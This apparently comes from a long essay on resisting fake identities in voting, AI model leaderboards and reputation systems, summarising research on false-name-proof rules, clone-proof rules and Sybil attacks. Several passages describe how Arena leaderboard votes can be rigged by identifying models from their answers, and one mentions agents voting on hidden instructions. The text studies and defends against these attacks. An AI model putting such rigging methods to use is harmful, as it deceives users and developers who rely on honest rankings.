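In 2011, Todo and others described a rule that prevents this by adding fixed ballots. The designer chooses a target in advance, say $30, and for n votes the rule adds n − 1 ballots at the target before taking the median. The votes above become 10, 20, 30, 30 and 60, so the fee is $30. Each extra account that votes for $60 also adds a ballot at $30, so the fee stays at $30. If the voters want $40, $50 and $60, all above the target, the fee is $40. In general, the rule picks the target if there are voters on both sides of it,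 and otherwise the vote nearest to it.

*False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (Todo, Okada and Yokoo, 2019) examines how far this exception extends. It looks for false-name-proof rules that are also efficient, meaning that no other option would be better for someone and worse for no one. Such rules exist if the options form a tree, like stops on a branching railway line. If the options form a circle, such rules exist only when there are at most five options, so none exists for choosing an hour of the day. On a grid, where options differ in two respects, they exist only if one respect has just two levels. The results for trees and circles also hold if everyone wants the chosen place as far away as possible, as with a waste dump.

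All these rules ignore how many people want each option. Todo and colleagues cite a proof that wherever an efficient false-name-proof rule exists, there is also one that ignores duplicate ballots and suits every voter just as well. A group that wants the number of supporters to matter therefore has to make creating a name take money or effort, or limit how many false names there can be.

### When extra votes cost something

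In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) found the best false-name-proof rule for choosing between two options when each voter's first ballot is free and each additional ballot costs c.

Their rule follows from one limit. An extra name is worth buying if it raises A's chance of winning by more than c, so the rule can let each further ballot raise that chance by at most c. A tie gives each side a chance of 1/2. If A leads by one vote, its chance can be at most 1/2 + c, with a lead of two it can be at most 1/2 + 2c, and so on up to certainty. If both options have at least one vote and A is not behind, the most responsive rule is therefore

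P(A) = min{1, 1/2 + c × (votes for A − votes for B)}

One voting rule guarantees a win to any option that receives all the votes. Wagman and Conitzer proved that no other neutral, false-name-proof rule that satisfies participation ever gives the leading option a better chance of winning.

The leader is certain to win once its margin reaches 1/(2c), the value of the outcome divided by twice the price of a name. A US phone verification costs $0.26 on average, so if the outcome is worth $100 to the manipulator, c = 0.0026 and the decisive margin is about 192 votes. If the outcome is worth $10,000, the margin is about 19,000 votes. The table also includes the British and Japanese averages.

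| Price of one extra name | Decisive margin, $100 stake | Decisive margin, $10,000 stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (UK) | 500 votes | 50,000 votes |
| $0.26 (US) | 192 votes | 19,231 votes |
| $4.93 (Japan) | 10 votes | 1,014 votes |

A manipulator who starts from a tie and buys the whole decisive margin pays half of her stake. This raises her chance of winning from one half to certainty, which is also worth half of her stake, so she gains nothing.

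In a small electorate, the rule stays close to a coin toss. With c = 0.0026 and a result of 520 to 480, the option with more votes has a 60% chance of winning. But margins usually grow with the electorate, while the decisive margin stays fixed at 192 votes. If 10,000 voters each independently have a 52% chance of preferring A, A leads by 400 on average, and its lead exceeds 192 about 98% of the time. Even if a million voters are each equally likely to prefer either option, the typical lead is about 1,000, and it falls short of 192 in only about 15% of elections.

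*Essays on Privacy, Information, and Anonymous Transactions* (Wagman, 2009) proves in general that, for any fixed cost c above zero, the probability that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1 as the electorate grows. When names are free, a larger electorate makes unanimity less likely, so the rule is more likely to decide by coin toss.

The result keeps c fixed, but larger electorates tend to make decisions with higher stakes. Suppose a town of 10,000 voters decides on a contract worth $100,000 to one firm, and an extra name costs $0.26. The decisive margin is then about 192,000 votes, 19 times the number of voters. If 9,000 people vote against the contract and 1,000 for it, the contract still has a 48% chance of approval. At $0.26 per name, once the outcome is worth more than $0.52 per voter to a single manipulator, only a unanimous vote decides it with certainty.

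The formula also assumes that each extra name costs the same. Setting up an AI agent to create the first account may take some effort, but the next thousand accounts may take very little. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extends the rule to other patterns of cost. If each further name costs at least as much as the one before, the formula still holds, using the cost of the first extra name. If names get cheaper in bulk, the leader's chance of winning is 1/2 plus the cost of holding as many names as the leader has votes, minus the cost of holding as many names as the other side has votes, as long as the result is below 1.

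Suppose the cost of extra names grows with the square root of their number, so that 100 cost $10 and 10,000 cost $100, and the outcome is worth $1,000. A lead of 101 to 26 then adds half a percentage point to the leader's chance of winning. A lead of 10,001 to 9,926, which is also 75 votes, adds 0.04 points. In a large vote, a bulk buyer pays very little for the last 75 names, so the rule can give those names only a little weight.

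Wagman and Conitzer's rule for three options assumes that voters care only about whether their favourite wins and that every option has at least one vote. Under this rule, a vote for one option can help another. With c = 0.3 and votes of 4, 2 and 1, the leader is certain to win. If the third option gains a vote, the leader's chance falls to 93%, and the second and third options each rise from zero to 3%. Wagman and Conitzer found no general formula for four or more options. They give an upper limit on how often a false-name-proof rule can pick the option with the most votes, and a way to compute a good rule by linear programming for a given cost and maximum number of votes.

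### When supporters share the cost

The costly-vote rule assumes that each voter pays for her own extra names. But supporters of the same option all benefit if it wins, so they may agree to share the cost. With c = 0.15 and a 2–2 tie, the two supporters of A could each buy one more ballot. This would raise A's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, and each supporter would gain 0.30 at a cost of 0.15.

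If A already has k supporters and they share the price of another vote, each pays only c/k. A rule that resists such groups can therefore let that vote raise A's chance by at most c/k. The best rule that Wagman and Conitzer found for this case gives the leader a chance of

P(A) = min{1, 1/2 + c/b + c/(b + 1) + … + c/(a − 1)}

where a is the leader's number of votes and b, which must be at least 1, is the other side's. With c = 0.15 and a count of 5 to 2, the first rule gives the leader a 95% chance and this one gives it 66%.

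When a and b are large, the sum is close to c times the natural logarithm of a/b, so the result depends on the ratio of the votes rather than the margin. A two-to-one lead adds 0.69c to the leader's chance of winning, however many people vote. With c = 0.0026, that chance is 50.2%. To be certain of winning, the leader would need a vote ratio 84 digits long.

A larger electorate therefore no longer helps. Wagman and Conitzer calculated how often the rule fails to choose the majority's option as the number of voters grows without limit:

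| Cost ratio c | Support for option A | Failure rate, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | between 1/3 and 2/3 | 40% |
| 0.01 | between 1/3 and 2/3 | 49% |
| 0.01 | between 10/21 and 11/21 (48% to 52%) | 49.9% |

A coin toss that ignored the ballots would fail 50% of the time.

The calculation assumes that supporters can commit to paying their shares. Strangers may not manage this, because each would prefer the others to pay. Political parties and trade associations already collect money from their supporters, so a designer who expects such groups to take part should not rely on the more responsive rule.

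### When only a limited share of votes is fake

Another approach assumes that identity checks keep out most fake accounts, so that at most a share s of the votes is fake, and designs the voting rule to tolerate that share. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) defines two guarantees for a vote between a proposal and the status quo. A rule is *safe* if fake votes cannot bring about a change that lacks a majority among genuine voters. It is *live* if genuine voters who are united enough can bring about a change even when all the fake votes oppose it.

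Genuine votes make up 1 − s of the total, so a proposal has a genuine majority if more than (1 − s)/2 of all votes are genuine votes for it. In the worst case for safety, every fake vote also supports it. A proposal can then have s + (1 − s)/2 of the votes without a genuine majority. To be safe, the rule must therefore require more than

s + (1 − s)/2 = 1/2 + s/2

of all votes. With 10% fakes, a change needs more than 55%.

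Liveness fails if genuine voters cannot reach this threshold alone. If all the fakes vote against a change, it can get at most 1 − s of the vote, which exceeds the threshold of 1/2 + s/2 only if s is below one third. If s is one third or more, the fakes can block every change, even one that all genuine voters want.

| Fake share of votes | Total vote a change must exceed | Genuine support it must exceed if all fakes oppose it |
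|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | impossible |

No other way of counting votes can raise the limit. Suppose 33 of 99 votes are fake. If all 66 genuine voters support a change and the fakes oppose it, the count is 66 to 33, and a live rule has to pass the change. If the fakes and half of the genuine voters support the change and the other half oppose it, the count is also 66 to 33, but a safe rule has to reject the change because it has no genuine majority. Since the counts are identical, no rule can be both live and safe.

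These guarantees are weaker than false-name-proofness. With 10% fakes, a proposal that has the support of between 50% and 61% of genuine voters passes if the fakes support it and fails if they oppose it. The rule also favors the status quo, which is reasonable only if delay does little harm. A manipulator who benefits from the current policy only has to block changes.

The result is compatible with Conitzer's theorem because the rule treats the status quo differently from the proposal and assumes a limit on fakes. If anyone can add names at will, s has no limit. To make up a third of the votes, a manipulator needs one fake for every two genuine voters. In a vote with 10,000 genuine voters, that means 5,000 fakes, which cost $1,300 at $0.26 per name.

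The organiser also has to estimate s, the share of voters who are fake. Shahaf and colleagues suggest picking voters at random and checking whether each is genuine, for example by looking at their Facebook profile. If 40 out of 400 turn out to be fake, s is probably between 7% and 13%. The cautious choice is 13%, which raises the threshold to 56.5%. Even this may be too low, because AI agents can now write profiles convincing enough that the checker may not recognise them as fake.

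The same approach works when voters choose a number, such as a fee. Shahaf and colleagues drop a share s of the votes, those furthest from the status quo on the side where the median falls. This has the same effect as adding that many votes for the status quo. Suppose the current fee is $10 and seven genuine voters want $8, $10, $12, $14, $16, $18 and $20, for a median of $14. Two fake votes for $100 move the median to $16, but adding two votes for $10 brings it back to $14. The rule with a fixed target works similarly, but it has to add n − 1 ballots because it assumes no limit on fakes.

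### When genuine voters stay away

Shahaf and colleagues assume that every genuine voter takes part. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption, and the limits become much stricter.

Suppose 1,000 accounts can vote, of which 100 are fake and 200 belong to genuine people who abstain. All 200 abstainers might oppose the proposal, and all 100 fake accounts might vote for it. A safe rule must therefore require more than 450 + 100 = 550 of the 800 votes cast, so that a proposal passes only if more than half of the 900 genuine people support it. The 700 genuine people who vote can reach that number, so the rule is also live. Meir and colleagues get the same threshold by adding 300 virtual votes for the status quo and applying majority rule.

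In general, with N accounts, S of them fake and A genuine abstainers, the threshold is (N + S)/2 and the genuine voters number N − S − A. The second number exceeds the first only if

3S + 2A < N

Meir and colleagues prove that no rule can be both safe and live beyond this limit. They give two examples meant to meet it, one with 20% fakes and 20% abstainers and the other with 10% fakes and 35% abstainers. Both fall exactly on the boundary, 3S + 2A = N, so the true limits are slightly lower.

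The condition is easier to meet if the genuine people who vote are a random sample of all genuine people. Abstainers then have roughly the same opinions as voters, so the rule only has to offset the fakes, which it does by adding one virtual vote for the status quo per fake. The limit becomes 3S + A < N, so fakes must make up less than a third of the votes cast.

Meir and colleagues cite a vote on part of the public budget in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only about 4,800 of 64,000 eligible people (7.5%) took part. If the abstainers' views are unknown, no rule could be both safe and live, even without fakes, because the voters are not a majority of those eligible. If the voters were a random sample of those eligible, the vote could tolerate just under 2,400 fakes. At $0.26 per name, reaching that limit would cost about $620.

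One remedy is to let people who don't vote delegate their vote to someone who does. In a vote between two options, if every absent person chooses a delegate who shares her view, the limit returns to one third of all accounts. Meir and colleagues show that delegation also works well for options on a line, even when very few people vote directly. However, they assume that each absent person delegates to the voter whose position is closest to her own, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

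With three or more options, adding virtual votes for the status quo to an ordinary count stops working at a lower share of fakes. Suppose 40 genuine voters want plan P, 38 want plan Q, and 22 fakes also vote for Q. To stop Q from winning with 60 votes, the rule would have to add at least 60 votes for the status quo. The fakes could then vote for the status quo instead, giving it 82 votes and blocking even a plan that all 78 genuine voters supported. Meir and colleagues recommend keeping the status quo unless an option gets more than 1/2 + s/2 of the votes, where s is the share of fakes. That threshold is 61 votes here. This restores the earlier limits, but the status quo can win even if nobody voted for it.

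### Votes on Moltbook

Moltbook, where AI agents rank posts by voting, far exceeded these limits when it opened in early 2026, since about 99% of its registered accounts were extra ones. Gal Nagli's registrations alone may have made up a third or more of the total. With that share of the votes, he could block any change under a rule that was safe against him.

If an agent upvotes a post because it followed someone else's hidden instructions, its vote has the same effect as a fake one, so s has to include it. An organiser who estimates s by sampling accounts would miss these votes, because each comes from an account with a real owner.

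## Cloned candidates and options

Someone who can't add voters to an election may still be able to add options. In 1934 the Democrat Charles Martin became governor of Oregon with 116,677 votes. Two Republicans, Peter Zimmerman and Joe Dunne, won 95,519 and 86,923 votes, nearly 60% of the total between them. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show how similar candidates can spoil an election for each other.

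The economist Nicolaus Tideman gave the problem its standard form in 1987. Two or more candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any of them. A voting rule satisfies *independence of clones* if adding or removing a clone never changes which outsiders win, or whether some member of the group wins. Tideman recalled winning a school election after he split his opponent's vote by nominating the opponent's best friend.

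### Two opposite failures

In plurality voting, where each voter names one favourite, clones split the votes of their shared supporters. Suppose 60 voters want a park and 40 want a car park. If two nearly identical park designs are on the ballot and the 60 park voters split evenly between them, each design gets 30 votes and the car park wins with 40. The car park's supporters therefore have a reason to submit the second design themselves.

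The Borda count has the opposite weakness. Each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. If three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, A wins by 3 points to 2. Now B's sponsor adds a copy that everyone ranks just below B:

| Ballots | Points for A | Points for B | Points for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters: A, B, copy | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 voters: B, copy, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
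| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins by 7 to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The copy gives B an extra point on every ballot, but gives A an extra point only on the ballots of A's supporters. More copies can overturn almost any majority. If 99 out of 100 voters prefer A, adding 99 inferior copies of B gives B 9,901 points and A 9,900.

### Rules that pass

Instant runoff passes Tideman's test. Voters rank the options, and the rule repeatedly eliminates the one with the fewest first places and transfers each of its ballots to the voter's next choice among the remaining options. In the park example, it eliminates one design, and that design's 30 votes go to the other. The remaining design then beats the car park by 60 to 40.

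The same reasoning works for any group of clones:

1. When the rule eliminates one clone, each of its ballots passes to another clone, because no outsider stands between them. The group's total number of first places stays the same.
2. When the rule eliminates an outsider, that outsider has fewer first places than any single clone, and so fewer than the whole group. The rule would also have eliminated it if one candidate had stood for the group.
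3. When only one clone remains, it holds all the group's first places. From then on, the count is the same as if the others had never stood.

A drawback of instant runoff is that it can reject an option that would beat every other one head to head. Suppose 40 voters rank A, C, B, another 35 rank B, C, A, and 25 rank C, A, B. C would beat A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35, but it is eliminated first because it has the fewest first-place votes. An option can also lose under instant runoff because some voters moved it up their ballots.

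Tideman proposed Ranked Pairs to avoid the first of these problems. It compares every two options head to head and accepts the results in order from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). The winner is the option that loses none of the accepted comparisons. Clones have the same margin against every outsider, so adding one only repeats existing comparisons with outsiders. Schulze's rule, which compares options by their strongest chains of head-to-head victories, passes for a similar reason: a chain through a clone is never stronger than the same chain through the original.

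Ties cause trouble for both rules. The original Ranked Pairs could fail Tideman's test when margins were equal. In 1989 Zavist and Tideman repaired it by letting one voter's ballot break ties, which gives that voter more influence than the others. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) has to make an exception for complete indifference. If no voter cares whether A or D wins, a fair rule chooses by lot, giving each name an equal chance. D then wins with probability 1/2, but if D is replaced with three copies, one of the copies wins with probability 3/4.

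Most familiar rules fail the test, and manipulators can often work out how to exploit them. *Cloning in Elections* (2014), by Edith Elkind, Piotr Faliszewski and Arkadii Slinko, studies the computational problem of determining which candidates could win if a manipulator replaced some of them with groups of clones. According to Berker and colleagues, a computer can quickly find a successful way to clone under many common rules.

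### Which copy wins

Independence of clones settles whether some member of a group wins, but leaves open which one. Berker and colleagues give an example with 12 voters, in which P1 and P2 are clones:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | P1 | P2 | Q | R |
| 2 | P2 | P1 | Q | R |
| 4 | Q | R | P2 | P1 |
| 3 | R | P2 | P1 | Q |

Plurality voting elects Q but would elect P1 if P2 withdrew. Instant runoff elects P1 either way, so it passes Tideman's test. Yet nine of the 12 voters prefer P2 to P1. Instant runoff eliminates P2 early because too few voters rank it first, before most of those nine voters' preferences between P1 and P2 can count.

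*Composition consistency*, a stronger condition from 1996, rules this out. The result must match that of a two-stage election that first chooses between groups of clones and then uses the same rule within the winning group. Here the P group wins the first stage and P2 wins the second, by 9 to 3. Instant runoff and Schulze's rule fail this condition in general. Ranked Pairs satisfies it when one fixed voter breaks ties.

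Berker and colleagues also show how to convert any rule that treats candidates alike into one that resists cloning. A program finds the groups of clones, including groups within groups, and applies the original rule at each level. The converted rule still treats voters equally if the original did. But a winning candidate can now lose when a voter ranks it higher, because the change may break up a group of clones.

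The two-stage method also makes it easier for candidates to see that standing is safe. Candidates may withdraw for fear of splitting their side's vote even when the voting rule makes that fear unfounded. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) studies this problem. Under instant runoff, P1 can imagine standing and R winning because Q has withdrawn, or withdrawing and P2 winning. She has to work through the cases to learn that standing is never worse. If the election first chooses the group and only then do its members decide whether to stand, the worst result of standing is that P2 wins, which is also the best result of withdrawing.

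### Why near-copies are harder

All these guarantees require every voter to rank the copies next to each other. In a large electorate, a few voters probably won't. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, shows that a few exceptions can be enough to break the guarantee, as in this vote, where only four of 405 voters separate A1 from A2:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 100 | A1, A2, C, D |
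| 100 | A2, A1, C, D |
| 100 | D, A1, A2, C |
| 101 | C, D, A1, A2 |
| 2 | A1, D, A2, C |
| 2 | A2, D, A1, C |

Without A2, instant runoff eliminates C first and D beats A1 by 203 to 202. With A2 on the ballot, the last two voters no longer put D first. D falls to 100 first places, one fewer than C, and is eliminated. A1 eventually wins because its sponsor added a near-copy. A manipulator who also controls a few voting accounts could cast the four separating ballots herself.

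Delemazure proves that with four or more options, instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule can all give a result that changes whichever of two near-clones withdraws, however few voters rank another option between them. Nobody knows whether any sensible rule avoids this. With three options, apart from ties, instant runoff lets at least one of the two withdraw without affecting the result, provided that no more than a third of voters rank the other option between them.

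Failures are much rarer in real votes than the theorem might suggest. Delemazure examined 1,070 Scottish local elections and found no exact clones, though parties often ran several candidates. For pairs that at least 80% of voters ranked together, instant runoff and Ranked Pairs passed the test 94% of the time, against 84% for plurality and Borda, but nobody had designed those candidates to exploit the voting rule.

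In a second dataset, groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarize their views. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of these 2,581 votes, about twice the 17.3% expected from random rankings. For near-clones in these votes, instant runoff passed 85% of the time and Borda 71%. Options from a single AI model may therefore be clones even when nobody is trying to manipulate the vote.

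### Weighting options by distance

Another approach measures how similar the options are, instead of inferring it from the ballots. A simple version would merge any two texts that differ by less than some threshold. But a language model can write variants that differ by slightly more than the threshold, wherever it is set. Similarity also isn't transitive, so the first text may resemble the second and the second the third, while the first and third have little in common.

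Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, average over many distance thresholds instead of choosing one. At each threshold, their method links every two posts that are closer together than that distance. Posts with the same links form a class, and each class gets an equal share of attention, which is split among its members. A post's weight is its average share over all thresholds up to a chosen maximum.

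Suppose a news feed holds two unrelated posts and the maximum threshold is 1. An attacker adds many variants of one post, each 0.1 away from the original and from one another. For thresholds above 0.1, which make up 90% of the range, the original and its variants form one class and get half the attention. For the remaining 10%, each counts separately, and together they get nearly all of it. Their total can't exceed 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55%, no matter how many variants the attacker adds. If every post had an equal chance of appearing, ten posts on the attacker's side would get 91%.

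Attackers can still gain by spreading their variants further apart, but then they have to write texts that really differ. Earlier methods, such as the one in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), worked only for points in ordinary geometric space, while this method accepts any consistent measure of distance. Someone still has to choose that measure, and a poor choice could make opposing arguments count as near-copies because they share most of their words. The method also discounts a thousand people who sincerely write the same thing, so it is better suited to a feed meant to show the range of opinions than to a count of supporters.

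### Floods of proposals

Proposals are even easier to clone than candidates. An AI agent can turn one draft of a club's new rules into a thousand, each with slightly different wording. A clone-proof voting rule helps only if members rank all the drafts, and they won't rank a thousand.

Suppose members submit 10 proposals and an agent adds 990 variants of an eleventh. If the site shows each member 11 proposals at random, about 90% of members see none of the 10, so the agent has effectively won before anyone votes. If the site instead gives each group of near-copies an equal share, each member sees on average ten proposals from members and one from the agent.

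However, grouping lets an opponent flood the site with clumsy variants of a rival's proposal, which then take up most of that group's share. Berriaud and colleagues guarantee every post some weight but leave the choice of the best version to a later step. The two-stage election is one way to make that choice. Members vote first between groups and then between versions within the winning group. A limit on proposals per account would reduce how much members have to read, but only if each account belongs to a different person.

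### AI model leaderboards

Developers of AI models face the same temptation. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each AI model has a fixed strength and that the stronger model's chance of winning grows with the gap in strength. Investors and customers pay attention to the resulting ranking.

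*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that if every pair of models meets equally often, this method ranks them in the same order as a Borda count of the votes. A weak copy could therefore help its original, as in the example with five voters. The paper also shows that cloning helps a developer even when voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, because the scores depend partly on luck. Each copy collects its own votes, and the developer benefits from whichever copy does best. If 20 developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 5% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies, its chance rises to 34%.

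The top models' scores are so close that luck can affect their order. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the first-placed model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. They simulated new votes, treating Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. In these simulations, some models rose seven or more places after their developer added a single copy. The gains were largest in categories with fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, such as coding, and much smaller in the main text ranking. The highest-ranked models gained little because they had few places left to climb.

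Developers had already been entering many variants. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 unnamed models on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose to publish only the variant they preferred. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer. To measure the role of luck, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

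The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues estimated from a simulation that testing ten variants would add about 100 points to the best score, but elsewhere gave a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. They did, but Arena ranked models without ties, so differences within the margin of error still decided places. Four models fell within the 17 points separating the copies, so even an 11-point gain could move a model up a place or two.

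The site's operators also argued that helping developers find their best model is part of a leaderboard's job. This is a fair defence of testing versions that really differ in quality, as the two versions of Cohere's larger model may have, but the scores of the smaller model's copies could differ only by luck.

### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of unreleased variants, and limiting how many variants each developer can test at once, for example to three. The operators adopted neither proposal. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated 30 April 2026), allows all developers to test multiple variants before release, limited only by the system's capacity.

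If a model collected votes before its release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also now publishes a list of retired models and, since July 2025, a log of changes to its methods. A later version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, limits the ranking to developers' own foundation models, which makes it harder to enter a slightly altered copy of another developer's model.

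New votes reduce the effect of luck on the chosen variant's score, since users judge it again after release. They would remove that effect entirely only if Arena discarded the earlier votes, and the policy doesn't commit Arena to doing so. New votes also don't address the case that Hays and colleagues study, in which a developer publicly releases several near-identical models.

Hays and colleagues propose asking each developer to rank its own models in advance. A model's score then can't exceed that of any model its developer ranked above it. If Cohere had entered its two identical copies under this rule and ranked the luckier one first, the scores would have stayed at 1,069 and 1,052. If it had ranked the other first, both would have scored 1,052. Since Cohere couldn't know which copy would be lucky, its best score would on average have been no higher than with one copy.

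In simulations, this rule reduced the average gain from cloning to roughly zero. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers made moderate mistakes about their own models. But the rule assumes that all models enter together. If developers can add models over time, a developer can keep entering new copies at the top of its list until one does well by chance.

Prompts can be cloned too. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) added up to 1,000 near-identical prompts that one of Google's Gemini models did badly on. Ratings under Elo, the chess rating system, became steadily more distorted, while a *clone-invariant* rating, which ignores exact copies, changed much less. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) traces such ratings to Nash averaging, which treats evaluation as a game between a player who picks models and an opponent who picks tasks. A copied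 task gives the opponent no new move, so it doesn't affect the ratings.

### Rigged votes

A clone-proof rule doesn't protect against extra voters. With enough extra accounts, the car park's supporters would win under instant runoff too, however many park designs were on the ballot. Asking developers to rank their own models wouldn't stop fake votes for one of those models either.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that simple software could identify a chosen model from its answers more than 95% of the time, so attackers could target their votes even though Arena hides models' names until a user has voted. In their simulation on past votes, moving a model from fifth to fourth place took 322 rigged votes, and moving it from fifth to first took 3,127. The attacker also had to enter about 18,000 prompts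 that didn't produce the target model in the first case, and about 206,000 in the second.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient method. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models also shifts the target's position. An attacker who identifies both models can therefore use every vote to help the target. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of rigged votes were enough to raise a model's rank.

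Arena's developers worked with Huang and colleagues on defences. The site already limited how fast users could vote and screened for bots, and it began adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA, though software can solve reCAPTCHA's image puzzles. The more an extra account costs, the more logins help. If each account needed a verified phone number and could enter 100 prompts a day, the 18,000 prompts needed to raise a model one place would take 180 accounts one day or 18 accounts ten days. At $0.10 per British number, verification would cost $18 for 180 accounts or $1.80 for 18.

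## Reputation scores and fake feedback

A reputation score builds up over years and follows a name from one deal to the next. Scores matter most among strangers. Loiseau's *Network Economics* (2016) compares two versions of a market in which 100 traders meet at random and can cheat each other. When the traders share a record of who cheated, honesty can last if each trader values the next round at least half as much as the present one. When they remember only their own partners, they must value it at least 99.5% as much, because they rarely meet the same person twice.

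A shared record of ratings is useful only if the ratings are real and sellers keep the same names. Suppose a shop has four honest ratings that average 3 stars. Its owner can raise the average to 4.6 by adding sixteen five-star ratings from extra accounts. At 12 cents per account, the average price of phone verification for Amazon, this costs $1.92.

She can also smear a rival. If the rival has 20 ratings averaging 4.6, ten one-star ratings from her accounts lower the average to 3.4. Or she can abandon the shop's name and reopen under a new one with no ratings, which is called *whitewashing*. Inflating and smearing need many accounts, so a site can look for accounts that act together. That check can miss a whitewasher, who may only use one account at a time.

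### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) describe a woman who falsely claimed to have an eating disorder in an online support group. Each time members found her out, she moved to another group and started again. Members of a group for parents of premature babies responded to a different impostor by checking one another's stories, and the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

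Their model shows why honest newcomers face this disadvantage. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains or loses anything. Everyone can see the record attached to each name, and in every round some players leave and the same number join.

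When names are permanent, players can keep everyone honest by cheating anyone who cheated without cause in the previous round. If players can change names freely, though, a cheat can collect her payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer with a clean record. In a large group, threatening to stop all cooperation after a single offence would soon make cooperation collapse, because somebody makes a mistake or acts out of malice in almost every round.

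A more reliable remedy is to make a new name worth less than an old one. In an arrangement Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues," established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway.

1. A veteran who cheats another veteran gets 2 instead of 1, so she gains 1.
2. She then has to return as a newcomer. If veterans cheat newcomers with probability q, a newcomer earns 1.9q less than a veteran in that round. Of this, 1.8q is what veterans take from her, and 0.1q is what she could have taken from newcomers.
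3. She has a 90% chance of still being in the game, so her expected penalty is 0.9 × 1.9q = 1.71q. This outweighs the gain of 1 if q is at least about 0.585.

Veterans therefore have to cheat almost three out of five newcomers they meet. An honest newcomer earns on average about nothing in her first round, instead of 1. She later recovers part of the loss by cheating newcomers herself, and each player averages about 9.5 over ten rounds instead of 10. The loss grows with faster turnover, and would be 14% instead of 5% if a quarter of the players left each round.

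Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no arrangement does noticeably better than letting veterans take from newcomers. Veterans must earn enough more than newcomers that they have no reason to start over under a new identity. Taking from newcomers creates that gap with the least waste, because veterans keep part of what newcomers lose. Limiting newcomers to small deals wastes more because nobody gains what the newcomers lose.

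Traders in real markets adopted similar customs. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's check to clear before sending the goods, but shipped to established buyers at once. When people traded *Magic* cards online, the trader without a reputation had to send cards first.

An entry fee would make the dues explicit, but it affects rich and poor players differently. Suppose a dollar matters 100 times as much to a poor player as to a rich one. To deter the rich player from cheating, the fee must lower his payoff by at least the 1 he would gain by cheating. The same fee lowers the poor player's payoff by at least 100. She can expect to gain only 10 from the game, so she stays out.

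Friedman and Resnick prefer a trusted intermediary who gives each person a single pseudonym for each community. Players could then welcome newcomers who hold such a pseudonym and distrust every other name. This restores full cooperation without revealing who anyone is, but the intermediary has to know that it has not already issued the same person a pseudonym for that community.

### Why no score can treat everyone alike

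A site could make inflation harder by giving more weight to ratings from highly rated users. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, works this way, because a link from a well-linked page counts for more. In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no *symmetric* score can be Sybil-proof. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so two accounts that swap names and ratings also swap scores.

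A symmetric reputation score, meaning one that ignores participants' names, can be manipulated by copying the network. The only exceptions are scores that rank everyone equally, which are useless. Suppose Ana ranks above Dan. Dan keeps his account and opens one new account for every participant, including Ana and himself. He has the new accounts rate one another exactly as the originals do. The network now has two identical halves, so a symmetric score must give Ana's copy the same score as Ana. Dan owns that copy, so one of his accounts now ranks level with her.

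Copying a whole network takes many accounts, but limiting the number of accounts doesn't restore the guarantee. According to Loiseau, every useful symmetric score fails in some network even if the attacker can add only one account. The theorem doesn't show how much an attacker would gain in a typical network.

### Trust measured from a starting point

Copying fails if the score starts from an account that the attacker doesn't control, such as yours, because Dan can't copy your decision to trust Ana. One way to compute such a score is to treat trust links as pipes with limited capacity. An account's score is then the *maximum flow* from you to it, which is the largest amount that can reach it through all the pipes together.

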